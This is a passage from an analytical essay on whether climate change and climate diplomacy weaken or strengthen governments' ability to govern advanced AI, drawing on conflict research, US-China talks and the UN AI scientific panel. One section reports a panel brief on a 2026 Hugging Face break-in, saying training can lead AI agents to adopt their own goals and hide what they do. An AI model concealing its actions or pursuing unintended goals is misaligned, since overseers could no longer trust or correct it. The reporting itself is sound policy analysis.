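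The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. On average, they thought it had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts. They put the chance of a substantial increase in risk at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C, assuming that societies stayed at their current level of development. A straight line between those figures gives about 18% for the 2.7°C projected under current policies. Individual experts' answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%.

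The experts also ranked 16 causes of conflict. They rated poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as the most influential. They ranked climate low on the list and were less certain about it than about any other cause.

In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, Hulme criticised Mach and colleagues for blurring the difference between climate and climate change. Their 3–20% estimate includes conflict risk from droughts and heatwaves that would have happened without any greenhouse gas emissions. Cutting emissions can't prevent those, so mitigation could have removed a smaller share of past conflict risk than the estimate suggests.

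A severe drought from 2007 to 2010 preceded Syria's civil war, and many people have blamed the war partly on climate change. *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change* (Hsiang and Burke, 2025) tries to calculate how much climate change raised the risk. Winter rainfall was 2.48 standard deviations below normal, and an earlier team had attributed 44% of the shortfall, or 1.08 standard deviations, to human activity. The 2015 review implied that each standard deviation of lasting drought raises conflict risk by about 3.5%. Multiplying 1.08 by 3.5% gives an increase of roughly 3.8%, close to the paper's headline estimate of 3.6% (90% range 1.1–7.3%). This increase is relative, so if Syria would otherwise have had a 20% chance of civil war, human-caused drought raised it to about 20.7%.

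That estimate assumes Syria responds to drought like an average country. It could be too high, because the newer studies find weaker effects, or too low, because it leaves out the unusual heat of those years. Koubi notes that researchers still disagree about whether the drought contributed to the war at all. Even at the top of the range, climate change would account for only a small part of the danger.

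She finds no robust evidence that competition for scarce resources directly causes fighting between groups. In the Sahel, for example, cattle raids can increase in wet years, when the animals are healthier and the rain washes away the raiders' tracks. There is better evidence that warming contributes to conflict through poverty and migration. A farmer whose crops have failed has less to lose by joining a rebel group, and a government that collects less tax has less money to help him or to fight the rebels.

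These routes depend heavily on policy. Burke and colleagues describe a study of India's rural job guarantee, which gave people work when the harvest was bad and weakened the link between poor monsoons and a Maoist rebellion. In Indonesia, poor rainfall led to less violence where farmers had irrigation than where they didn't. Mexico's cash payments to poor families weakened the link between heat and murder, but the effect wore off within five years.

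### Why scarcity alone should not cause a war

The economist Chris Blattman gives a theoretical reason to doubt that shortages cause wars. As 80,000 Hours explains in its notes to an interview with him about his book *Why We Fight*, war is so expensive that both sides should be able to find a deal they prefer. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they sometimes fail to find one.

Suppose two countries dispute a river worth 100 units. Country A would have a 60% chance of winning a war for it, and fighting would do 20 units of damage to each country, whoever wins. On average, A would gain 60 − 20 = 40 from a war and B would gain 40 − 20 = 20. Any peaceful split that gives A between 40 and 80 therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

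If a drought cuts the value of the river to 70, A would gain 22 from a war and B would gain 8, so any split that gives A between 22 and 62 is better for both than war. That range is still 40 wide, because its width depends on the total cost of the war, not the amount of water. The drought makes both countries poorer but gives neither a new reason to fight.

For a war to start, something else has to go wrong, and *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) lists the possibilities. Leaders may not bear the costs of the war themselves. They may want something that a deal can't give them, such as revenge. Each side may be unsure how strong or determined the other is. Each may also misread how the other sees the world. Finally, one side may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep to the deal once it becomes stronger.

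Shortages can cause or worsen several of these problems, which gives people who worry about climate change a reply. Mach and colleagues suggest that economic shocks could break a bargain between groups if they hurt one group more than another. A drought that ruins one side's economy changes the balance of power, so the old deal no longer reflects who would win a war. Shortages can also lower the cost of war, since unemployed farmers are easier to recruit. If the cost in the example fell from 20 to 10 for each country, the range of acceptable deals would halve, and a smaller misjudgement could lead to war.

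The problem of keeping promises is the most dangerous of the five for countries that share a river. Suppose the river is worth 100 a year for two years, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it. The downstream country loses 20 by fighting, whether or not it wins. It has a 70% chance of winning now, but next year its rival will finish a dam that controls the flow, and that chance will fall to 20%. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. A war next year would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so the rival would have no reason to offer it any water then. Peace is therefore worth at most 100, the value of the whole river this year. The downstream country will fight, although both countries would be better off if the rival could make a binding promise to share.

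The dam causes the harm in this example, but a drought could make that harm much worse. Egypt, which gets 90% of its fresh water from the Nile, fears this could happen with a large dam in Ethiopia. But Koubi points out that countries have usually cooperated over shared water.

If Blattman is right, less water doesn't simply lead to more war, but climate change could still break a bargain that was already fragile. In E-International Relations' *Interview* with him, Blattman is glad that researchers are giving up "theory-less regressions" of climate on conflict. They now ask why peaceful bargaining fails. That question is also more useful for AI, because an agreement to limit AI would depend on promises that each country could regret once it became stronger.

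### War between great powers

Almost none of the statistical evidence concerns wars between powerful countries. Mach and colleagues excluded wars between states. The 2015 review includes some historical studies, which linked cold periods to wars in Europe and elsewhere in the northern hemisphere between 1400 and 1900. Those were farming societies in a cool period, when cold weather ruined harvests, so they are a poor guide to how the United States and China would respond to heat.

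As the Arctic ice melts, Russia, Norway and other countries may compete for the oil, gas and minerals beneath it, a danger that comes from new resources rather than scarcity. Koubi also cites research suggesting that countries receiving climate migrants may become more likely to start conflicts with the migrants' home countries. But Halstead points out that the disputes most likely to cause a war between the United States and China have little to do with the climate.

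India and Pakistan are the strongest case for a link between climate change and dangerous wars. Both have nuclear weapons and face extreme heat, and most of Pakistan's irrigation water comes from rivers it shares with India. Studies have also found more riots between Hindus and Muslims in India when rainfall is low. Halstead thinks climate change would most plausibly lead to war between states by causing harvests to fail, which would cause civil conflict that then spreads across a border. He cites some evidence that countries in civil conflict are more likely to get into military disputes with others.

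The history of the Indus suggests that politics threatens water sharing more than scarcity does. India and Pakistan divided the rivers between them in a 1960 treaty, which survived their wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. India suspended its participation in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, and in May the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones.

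A terrorist attack set off that crisis, not a drought. The conflict damaged cooperation over water, whereas in the water-war story, disputes over water lead to conflict. But the suspension also made promises less credible. Pakistan now has more reason to fear that India will use its position upstream, and a run of dry years would make that fear worse. Climate change could therefore make the next crisis more dangerous even if something else starts it.

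Nobody knows how much more dangerous warming makes the rivalry between India and Pakistan. Studies of civil conflict suggest increases of a few per cent, but those figures may not apply to two nuclear-armed states. A nuclear war in South Asia would matter enormously for AI, because it could disrupt trade and diplomacy everywhere. A crisis short of war would mostly occupy leaders in Washington and Beijing for a few weeks. Restoring the water treaty would address the two countries' loss of trust more directly than cutting emissions would.

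### What disasters do to governments

Disasters can weaken a government even without a war. The government has to spend money on relief while its tax revenue falls, and may have to move soldiers and police away from other duties. Koubi reviews evidence that armed groups take advantage of this. Terrorist attacks tend to increase after disasters because security forces are stretched, and civil wars can last longer. Some governments respond to the unrest with repression. Governments that distribute aid unfairly also lose support among the people they neglect.

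How badly a disaster damages public finances depends heavily on whether the government can borrow. The United States borrowed trillions of dollars during Covid-19 and kept its regulators open. A poor country that already pays high interest may have to cut other services to rebuild its roads, leaving it more vulnerable to the next disaster.

Governments also fall more often in years of harsh weather. The 2015 review lists studies that link low or declining rainfall to changes of leader, and one that covers coups around the world from 1960 to 2005. Coups usually damage a state, but other changes of leader may not. Voters who remove a government for mishandling a drought are using their institutions as intended, and the next government may be more competent. A count of leaders who lost office therefore overstates the loss of state capacity.

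Heat can also affect officials directly. In one experiment described by Burke and colleagues, police officers in a training exercise were more likely to draw and fire their weapons at an attacker when the room was hot. In another, researchers in Nairobi and Berkeley had people play a game in which they could destroy other players' winnings. Heat made players from politically disadvantaged groups in Nairobi more destructive. These results may matter for policing in hot countries, but they matter less for AI rules, which are written in air-conditioned offices.

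The experts interviewed by Mach and colleagues came closest to answering the general question. They considered weak government one of the most important causes of conflict but judged that climate had so far had relatively little effect on it. Where climate did act through weak government, it usually made conflict more likely. This suggests that the damage version is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size, at least for warming so far. However, the experts considered only armed conflict, and they warned that a much hotter world could expose societies to unprecedented problems.

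Warming may also do harm that nobody has measured. The International Growth Centre points out that climate stress can erode trust in government and weaken institutions long before any fighting starts, and it calls for research on these subtler changes. Such research would be more relevant to AI policy than another estimate of the effect on riots. Until it is done, we can't conclude from the small effect on violence that the effect on institutions is also small.

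### Whether the harm falls on the countries that matter for AI

The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are, have a large say in how governments regulate AI, as do the European Union and Britain. The best evidence of harm from warming comes from other parts of the world. Burke and colleagues found effects on group violence mainly in low- and middle-income countries, especially those that depend on farming.

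Income seems to explain much of the difference. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues divided Africa into one-degree squares, roughly 110 kilometres across at the equator, and compared temperature with armed conflict over three decades. Heat had a far smaller effect on conflict in the richer countries. Rich countries may protect their citizens better from a bad harvest, or stop rebellions more effectively before they spread. The United States is much richer than any country in that sample, so conflict there should be even less sensitive to heat, though the pattern may not hold so far beyond the data.

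China is a less certain case because it is poorer than the United States and its droughts led to peasant revolts between 1470 and 1900. The link between drought and revolt weakened where farmers adopted the sweet potato, which tolerates drought. But China is now an industrial country with a powerful state, so a failed harvest is unlikely to threaten its government as it once did.

Growth should protect more countries over time, unless warming slows it. Burke and colleagues worry about a trap in which climate change keeps poor countries poor, poverty keeps them sensitive to the climate, and the resulting conflict makes them poorer. This would be terrible for the people who live there, but it would weaken AI governance mainly if an AI agreement needed those countries to take part, or if their troubles spread to other countries.

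The effects of warming can spread to distant countries, for example through food prices. Droughts in Russia and floods in Asia pushed up the price of grain and contributed to riots in Egypt and Mozambique. But richer countries can outbid poorer ones for food, so higher prices again mostly harm weak states. Migration is more likely than food prices to change politics in Europe and the United States, though its effect on AI policy could go either way. A nationalist government might reject an international agreement and still want strict control over AI companies at home.

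### When a crisis makes a government stronger

Some disasters leave a country better prepared. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch built the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers. India's job guarantee also gave the state a new way to help people through bad harvests. Koubi cites research suggesting that violence may fall for a while after a disaster if government or foreign aid reduces support for rebels.

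She also thinks cooperation is probably a more common response to climate problems than violence, and that researchers have neglected it. If she is right, the published studies give too gloomy a picture, because people who set out to study conflict look for places where it happened. A list of successes would have the opposite bias. The Netherlands may have learned from the 1953 disaster because it was already rich and well governed, so its response may not show that disasters strengthen states.

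Covid-19 was a much larger test. The unity it brought was brief, and Ord concludes that people who want to use such a period have to act quickly. In Britain and the United States, spending on pandemic preparedness was weak from the start. Specialists had expected governments to overspend in a panic and then lose interest, so they had planned to protect the money from later cuts and to make sure it covered more than a repeat of Covid-19.

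Covid-19 killed millions of people within a few years and still did not persuade the American and British governments to prepare properly for the next pandemic. Climate disasters such as floods and heatwaves seem even less likely to persuade them to prepare for AI. But the pandemic also gives little support to the idea that climate damage will leave governments too weak to regulate AI. It was a larger shock than most climate disasters, and both governments were still able to regulate AI afterwards if they chose to.

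### Damage or distrust

The evidence supports a modest form of the damage version in poor and badly governed countries. Warming makes civil conflict there somewhat more likely, and disasters use up money and security forces that those governments can't easily replace. The evidence gives little reason to think that warming will make the American or Chinese government incapable of dealing with AI. A great-power war might do that, but nobody has been able to link such a war to the climate. The evidence also favours adaptation over mitigation, because job guarantees, irrigation and cash payments can weaken the link between warming and conflict within a few years.

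The response version is more likely to apply to the leading AI powers, because it requires distrust between governments rather than their collapse, and a rich, stable country can still break a promise. The bargaining argument explains why this would matter for AI, since a government that has seen its rival abandon one agreement has less reason to trust it with another. But researchers have counted riots, murders and wars, not failed negotiations, so their work can't show how often climate disputes erode trust in this way. The response version is therefore the more plausible route from climate change to AI risk, but the damage version has more evidence behind it.

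## Does cooperation on climate help countries govern AI?

Governments can copy the design of a climate institution, such as a scientific panel or a system for reporting emissions, even if it has failed. But they can gain trust or skill only from climate cooperation that works, so only those gains would justify doing more climate work for the sake of AI.

The practice and response versions of the capacity argument both hold only if success or failure on climate carries over to AI. The best test is the relationship between the United States and China, because any agreement to limit advanced AI would achieve little without them.

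### A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC

In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI division, suggested that oversight of AI could start with a body like the IPCC, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. In 2024 governments promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. The General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 experts, and its co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

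Like the IPCC, the AI panel summarises existing research so that governments can argue from the same evidence. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and that one cycle of reports takes six to seven years. The AI panel, by contrast, reports every year, and no assembly of governments decides its rules. Between reports, it can publish short briefs that go through less scientific review.

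Tony Oweke, who wrote the analysis, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over its members, but rich countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

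The AI panel's founders therefore learned from the IPCC's faults as well as its strengths. The IPCC's approval meetings have become harder as climate change has become more political, and its seven-year cycle is too slow for AI. The founders could learn these lessons whether or not climate policy was going well. The General Assembly created the AI panel seven months after Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement, the main treaty on cutting emissions.

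The panel quickly produced a preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months (The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026).

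Its first brief came out in September and dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. An IPCC assessment of the same incident might have taken until the 2030s. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises the findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal and surroundings that let it do so. The panel found that all three were now present together in a real system. It blamed poor cybersecurity first, but was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

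A fast, independent panel can still frame the problem badly. Eryk Salvaggio complains in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He fears that governments will copy the omission into their policies.

Shared evidence does not produce agreement either. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of the most advanced AI two days after the panel's brief. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the American representative said talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. In November a UN committee backed a larger role for the UN in AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI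 governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had introduced the text, and the United States, Britain and the European Union objected to it. On climate, the IPCC published its first report in 1990, yet the world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than it did then.

### Which climate lessons carry over

Governments and campaigners can copy strategies from climate policy as well as institutions. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, the law professors Wiener and Rowell (2025) look to climate policy for lessons about advanced AI. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* draws on the American energy industry, which has had to adjust to shale gas, batteries and cheap solar power within about 20 years.

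The most specific advice comes from *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate advocacy. One lesson comes from the 1.5°C target, which campaigners led the public to see as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain why all was not lost. The essay suggests that arguments about when AGI will arrive could end the same way. It also argues that campaigners were wrong to treat adaptation as surrender for so long, and that people in AI safety should prepare society for dangerous systems as well as try to prevent them.

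Disasters rarely change policy by themselves. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to policy changes in proportion to the problem. The essay adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a movement and ready-made ideas as well as a crisis. On this view, the Hugging Face break-in was unlikely to produce strong rules, because AI safety has plenty of ideas but no mass movement.

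Differences between the two problems limit these lessons. Billions of people and businesses emit greenhouse gases, while a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen governments control the most advanced AI. An agreement among a few parties would therefore achieve more for AI than for climate, and experience of negotiating among nearly 200 countries is less relevant. Second Thoughts adds that AI safety measures would cost very little compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the energy system.

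The most important point in *Notes from the other existential risk* is that clean energy now often costs less than fossil fuels, so governments and companies that don't care about the climate adopt it anyway. Safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI, and limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model. The essay also notes that many campaigners saw China as a wrecker after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, yet it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The essay concludes that people shouldn't write China off as a partner on AI. That may be good advice, but China had strong commercial reasons to build solar panels, and we can't tell from its record whether it would keep a promise that cost it money or reduced its power.

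Some skills do grow with practice. Second Thoughts credits much of the detail in the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022, to organisations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know politicians. Existing climate groups could use those relationships to help with AI. But Second Thoughts recommends building similar organisations for AI, which would develop the same skill more directly. The skill also did not protect the law for long, since Congress ended or cut short many of its tax credits in 2025.

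### Climate talks and AI talks between the United States and China

The table sets the two sets of talks beside the wider relationship between the countries.

| Date | Wider relationship | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Regular summits; a deal in 2015 against stealing trade secrets by hacking | Obama and Xi announce targets together in 2014; both countries join the Paris Agreement in 2016 | No dedicated talks |
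| 2017–2020 | Trade war, then Covid-19 | Trump takes the United States out of Paris | No dedicated talks |
| 2021 | Poor | Biden rejoins Paris; joint declaration at the Glasgow conference | No dedicated talks |
| August 2022 | Crisis over Taiwan | China suspends talks | No dedicated talks |
| November 2022 | Biden and Xi meet in Bali | Talks resume | No dedicated talks |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet in California | Joint statement the day before | Leaders agree to hold talks |
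| 2024 | Fairly stable | Talks continue | Talks in Geneva in May; leaders agree in November that humans should control nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | Trade war, then a truce | Trump orders a second exit from Paris | Talks frozen |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | Second Paris exit already in force | Leaders agree to start a dialogue |
| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | No agreement announced | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
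| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | United States sends no delegation to the UN climate conference | Leaders agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

Cooperation on climate and cooperation on AI have each happened without the other. The two countries made several climate agreements before they held any dedicated talks on AI, and in 2026 they made three agreements on AI while the United States was abandoning its climate commitments. Both kinds of cooperation advanced at the same time only in 2023 and 2024. Military contacts and cooperation against drug trafficking were also recovering then, so a general improvement in relations could explain the progress in all four areas.

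The clearest evidence that climate talks between the US and China depend on their wider relationship comes from August 2022. Three days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, migration, criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs, although the quarrel had nothing to do with climate. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had warned the American climate envoy John Kerry a year earlier that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert.

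When China withdrew from climate talks in 2022, it probably chose them because the United States valued them and would see their loss as a punishment. This resembles Eyal's account of one country holding back cooperation that another wants. An AI channel would have the same weakness, because the more Washington depended on it, the more useful cutting it off would be to Beijing in the next crisis over Taiwan. Diplomats could therefore try to agree in advance that warnings about AI accidents will continue whatever else happens.

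Obama and Xi's 2014 climate announcement is the best candidate for a case in which climate cooperation led to cooperation on another subject. It came ten months before their agreement on hacking and may have made that agreement easier to reach. But the United States had also been threatening China with sanctions over hacking, which could explain the second agreement on its own. Any trust the climate deal built did not prevent a trade war four years later.

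Two weaker candidates are the climate statements that the countries issued in 2021 and 2023, shortly before their leaders met. The 2023 meeting led to the first AI talks. But in both years, officials had already agreed in principle that the leaders would meet, so the statements didn't bring about the meetings, though they may have improved the mood.

The 2026 revival of AI talks between China and the US began with trade. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the May agreement as the end of a two-year freeze. According to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters, trade negotiators now do most of the coordination on AI because they meet often and have a fairly stable channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the teams discussed AI in September during a round of economic and trade consultations.

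This gives some support to the practice version of the argument, but very little to the idea that climate talks provide the practice. Officials who already talked regularly could take on a new subject quickly, as the argument predicts, but they had gained their practice on tariffs. Someone who wanted American and Chinese officials to build working relationships for the sake of AI would have done better to support trade talks than climate talks.

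Even a good diplomatic channel needs people who understand AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want each side to send technical experts along with senior officials, partly because the 2024 Geneva talks stalled. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and covers problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. Climate negotiators have no special expertise in these problems.

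The agreements of 2026 are still small. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the new dialogue to share methods for testing AI and set up direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent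 says* (2026). In the same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

So governments can exchange warnings without much trust and without any cooperation on climate. They would need far more trust for the kind of enforced slowdown that Greenblatt thinks would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Supporters of the practice version can still argue that a long record of kept climate promises would help build that trust, and twelve years of relations between two countries is too little evidence to rule out a small effect. But no such record of kept promises exists, and the United States is currently making it harder to build one.

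### What American withdrawal from climate agreements has done to AI talks

The second American exit from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and the United States is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The government sent no official delegation to COP31, the annual UN climate conference, held in Turkey in November, but many American politicians went anyway. Encouraged by the Democrats' success in that month's elections, governors and members of Congress promised that their country would return to the agreement "with humility", according to Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026).

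Congress can't make the United States rejoin, because that decision belongs to the president, and the next presidential term begins in January 2029. A new president could return the country to the Paris Agreement within about a month, as Biden did in 2021, although lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the UN climate convention would need a new Senate vote. Other governments would also know that the United States had already joined and left the agreement twice.

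Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected people to judge COP31 less by its results than by who took over the leading role the United States had given up. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, said in a statement, *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, that the conference produced few meaningful commitments, and blamed rich countries for blocking money for poorer ones.

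The American withdrawals are evidence against the claim that failure on climate damages other talks, because China did not make its cooperation elsewhere depend on American climate policy after either one. After the first withdrawal, in Trump's first term, the two countries fell out mainly over tariffs and technology. Less than four months after the second took effect, China agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States. At the September summit, it also promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal.

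This is a weak test of the response version in one respect, because China loses less from American withdrawal than a country like Bangladesh does. China may even gain, since it sells solar panels and has more room to lead. The anger Eyal describes is mainly in poorer countries, so it should show up at the UN.

The November vote on AI largely divided rich countries from developing ones. The same day, the committee also argued over language aimed at the European Union's carbon border charge, a levy on some imports that many exporting countries resent. But the countries that opposed the AI text objected to its procedure and its approach to technology, and Cuba, speaking for the other side, wanted developing countries to have a real part in making and governing AI. None of the reported objections concerned climate. Rich and developing countries have so many old disputes that a similar split on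 two subjects is weak evidence that one split caused the other.

The withdrawals may do slower damage by making American promises less believable. A Chinese negotiator has good reason to doubt that an AI agreement with one president would bind the next. Trump's 2018 exit from the Iran nuclear deal already gave grounds for that doubt, so the climate exits only strengthen it. The better lesson is again about design, since an AI treaty could penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade in the harmful chemicals with those countries. The Paris Agreement has no such penalty, so a country can leave it with almost no consequences.

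### Does concern about one threat crowd out the other?

Even if climate work helps a little with AI, it could also do harm by drawing attention away from AI. Some climate campaigners worry more about the reverse, that AI could draw attention away from climate change. Both concerns rest on what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one.

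Covid-19 allowed researchers to test whether a new worry makes people less concerned about climate change. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but did not worry about it less. People who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too.

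Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a closer test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. They became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the present problems than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

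Events since 2023 fit this result. That spring, open letters and newspaper articles made extinction from AI a mainstream subject, and critics complained that this would distract governments from discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and employment. Google searches for the best-known critics of AI's present harms held steady or rose. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The British government's AI summit that November is a partial exception, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction.

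Fear of extinction does not dominate public opinion either. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI. Only 27% worried about AI systems escaping control, the least common worry on the list.

All this evidence concerns other harms from AI. Extinction fears are most likely to displace attention to those harms, because the same officials and journalists cover both. But a general rise in interest in AI could also bring those harms more attention, which it wouldn't do for climate change. The lack of displacement within AI should therefore reassure climate campaigners only slightly.

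A more serious limit is that people give up nothing by telling a researcher they are worried, whereas a president's time is scarce. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Speeches have not grown much longer, so some other topic must have received less time. That topic wasn't necessarily climate change, which the Secretary-General listed beside runaway AI and inequality as one of "three existential threats".

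Climate and AI didn't compete at the 2026 summits between Trump and Xi, because Trump had already dropped climate for his own reasons. They could compete under a president who wanted progress on both. If the United States had one valuable concession to offer China, such as looser limits on chips, and traded it for a promise to close coal plants, it would have nothing left to offer for an agreement on AI inspections. A president could also propose one deal covering both, but then a dispute over coal could hold up the AI inspections, as the quarrel over Taiwan held up climate talks.

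Party politics is a further drawback. Democrats made up much of the unofficial American presence at COP31, while a Republican president who rejects climate agreements negotiated the new AI channel with China. An AI campaign that presented itself as part of the climate movement might have gained experienced organisers but alienated the White House. AI safety is not yet as closely identified with one American party as climate is, and that may matter more than any help the climate movement could offer.

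Climate work and AI safety overlap on electricity. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, close to 3% of the world's electricity. Climate groups therefore have their own reason to oppose a rapid expansion of data centres, and some people in AI safety would welcome a slower one. But the alliance would be narrow, because a data centre that runs on nuclear or solar power would satisfy many climate campaigners without making the AI inside it safer.

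## Can climate work take effect before advanced AI arrives?

Climate work can make AI safer only if it takes effect before advanced AI arrives, or at least before governments have decided how to handle it. Emission cuts take about 20 years to change the temperature noticeably, while some well-known forecasters now think AI could do all office work by the end of 2027. This mismatch in timing is a serious problem for the capacity argument, but it affects some kinds of climate work much more than others.

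### How long emission cuts take to change the temperature

Carbon dioxide leaves the air very slowly. If the world halved its emissions, the gas would still build up, but more slowly, so further warming would slow but the planet wouldn't cool.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report found that strong, rapid and sustained emissions cuts begin to affect temperature trends after around 20 years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). In every scenario the IPCC considered, the planet keeps warming until at least the middle of the century. The IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that cuts visibly slow the rise in carbon dioxide within five to ten years, but natural variability hides their effect on temperature for much longer.

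The table gives central estimates of warming since pre-industrial times from the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021).

| Scenario | 2021–2040 | 2041–2060 | 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions fall quickly (SSP1-2.6) | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 1.8°C |
| Emissions stay near today's level until mid-century (SSP2-4.5) | 1.5°C | 2.0°C | 2.7°C |
| Emissions keep rising (SSP3-7.0) | 1.5°C | 2.1°C | 3.6°C |

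The middle scenario ends close to where current policies lead. Compared with it, rapid emissions cuts have no visible effect on global temperature around 2030 and lower it by about 0.3°C around 2050. Assuming the difference grows steadily between those dates, it would be less than 0.1°C in 2035. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, can change the global temperature by more than that from one year to the next.

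These scenarios assume that the cuts began around 2020, so someone deciding what to do now should expect even less by 2035. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45°C, so:

warming avoided = 0.45°C × (billions of tonnes avoided ÷ 1,000)

The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Cutting that by 5% every year from 2027, instead of holding it steady, would avoid about 19 billion tonnes by the end of 2030, 79 billion by 2035 and 420 billion by 2050. The planet would be about 0.01°C cooler in 2030 than with steady emissions, 0.04°C cooler in 2035 and 0.2°C cooler in 2050. Scientific American's *Slash CO2, Then Wait—and Wait—for Temperatures to Drop* describes a study that used a climate model to test cuts of the same size and found that the rate of warming would not change detectably for at least 20 years.

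Methane is the main exception, because most of it breaks down within about a decade. More than 100 governments have promised to cut the world's methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030, which would avoid about 0.2°C of warming by 2050. But burning less coal also removes sulphur particles that reflect sunlight, which cancels some of the early benefit.

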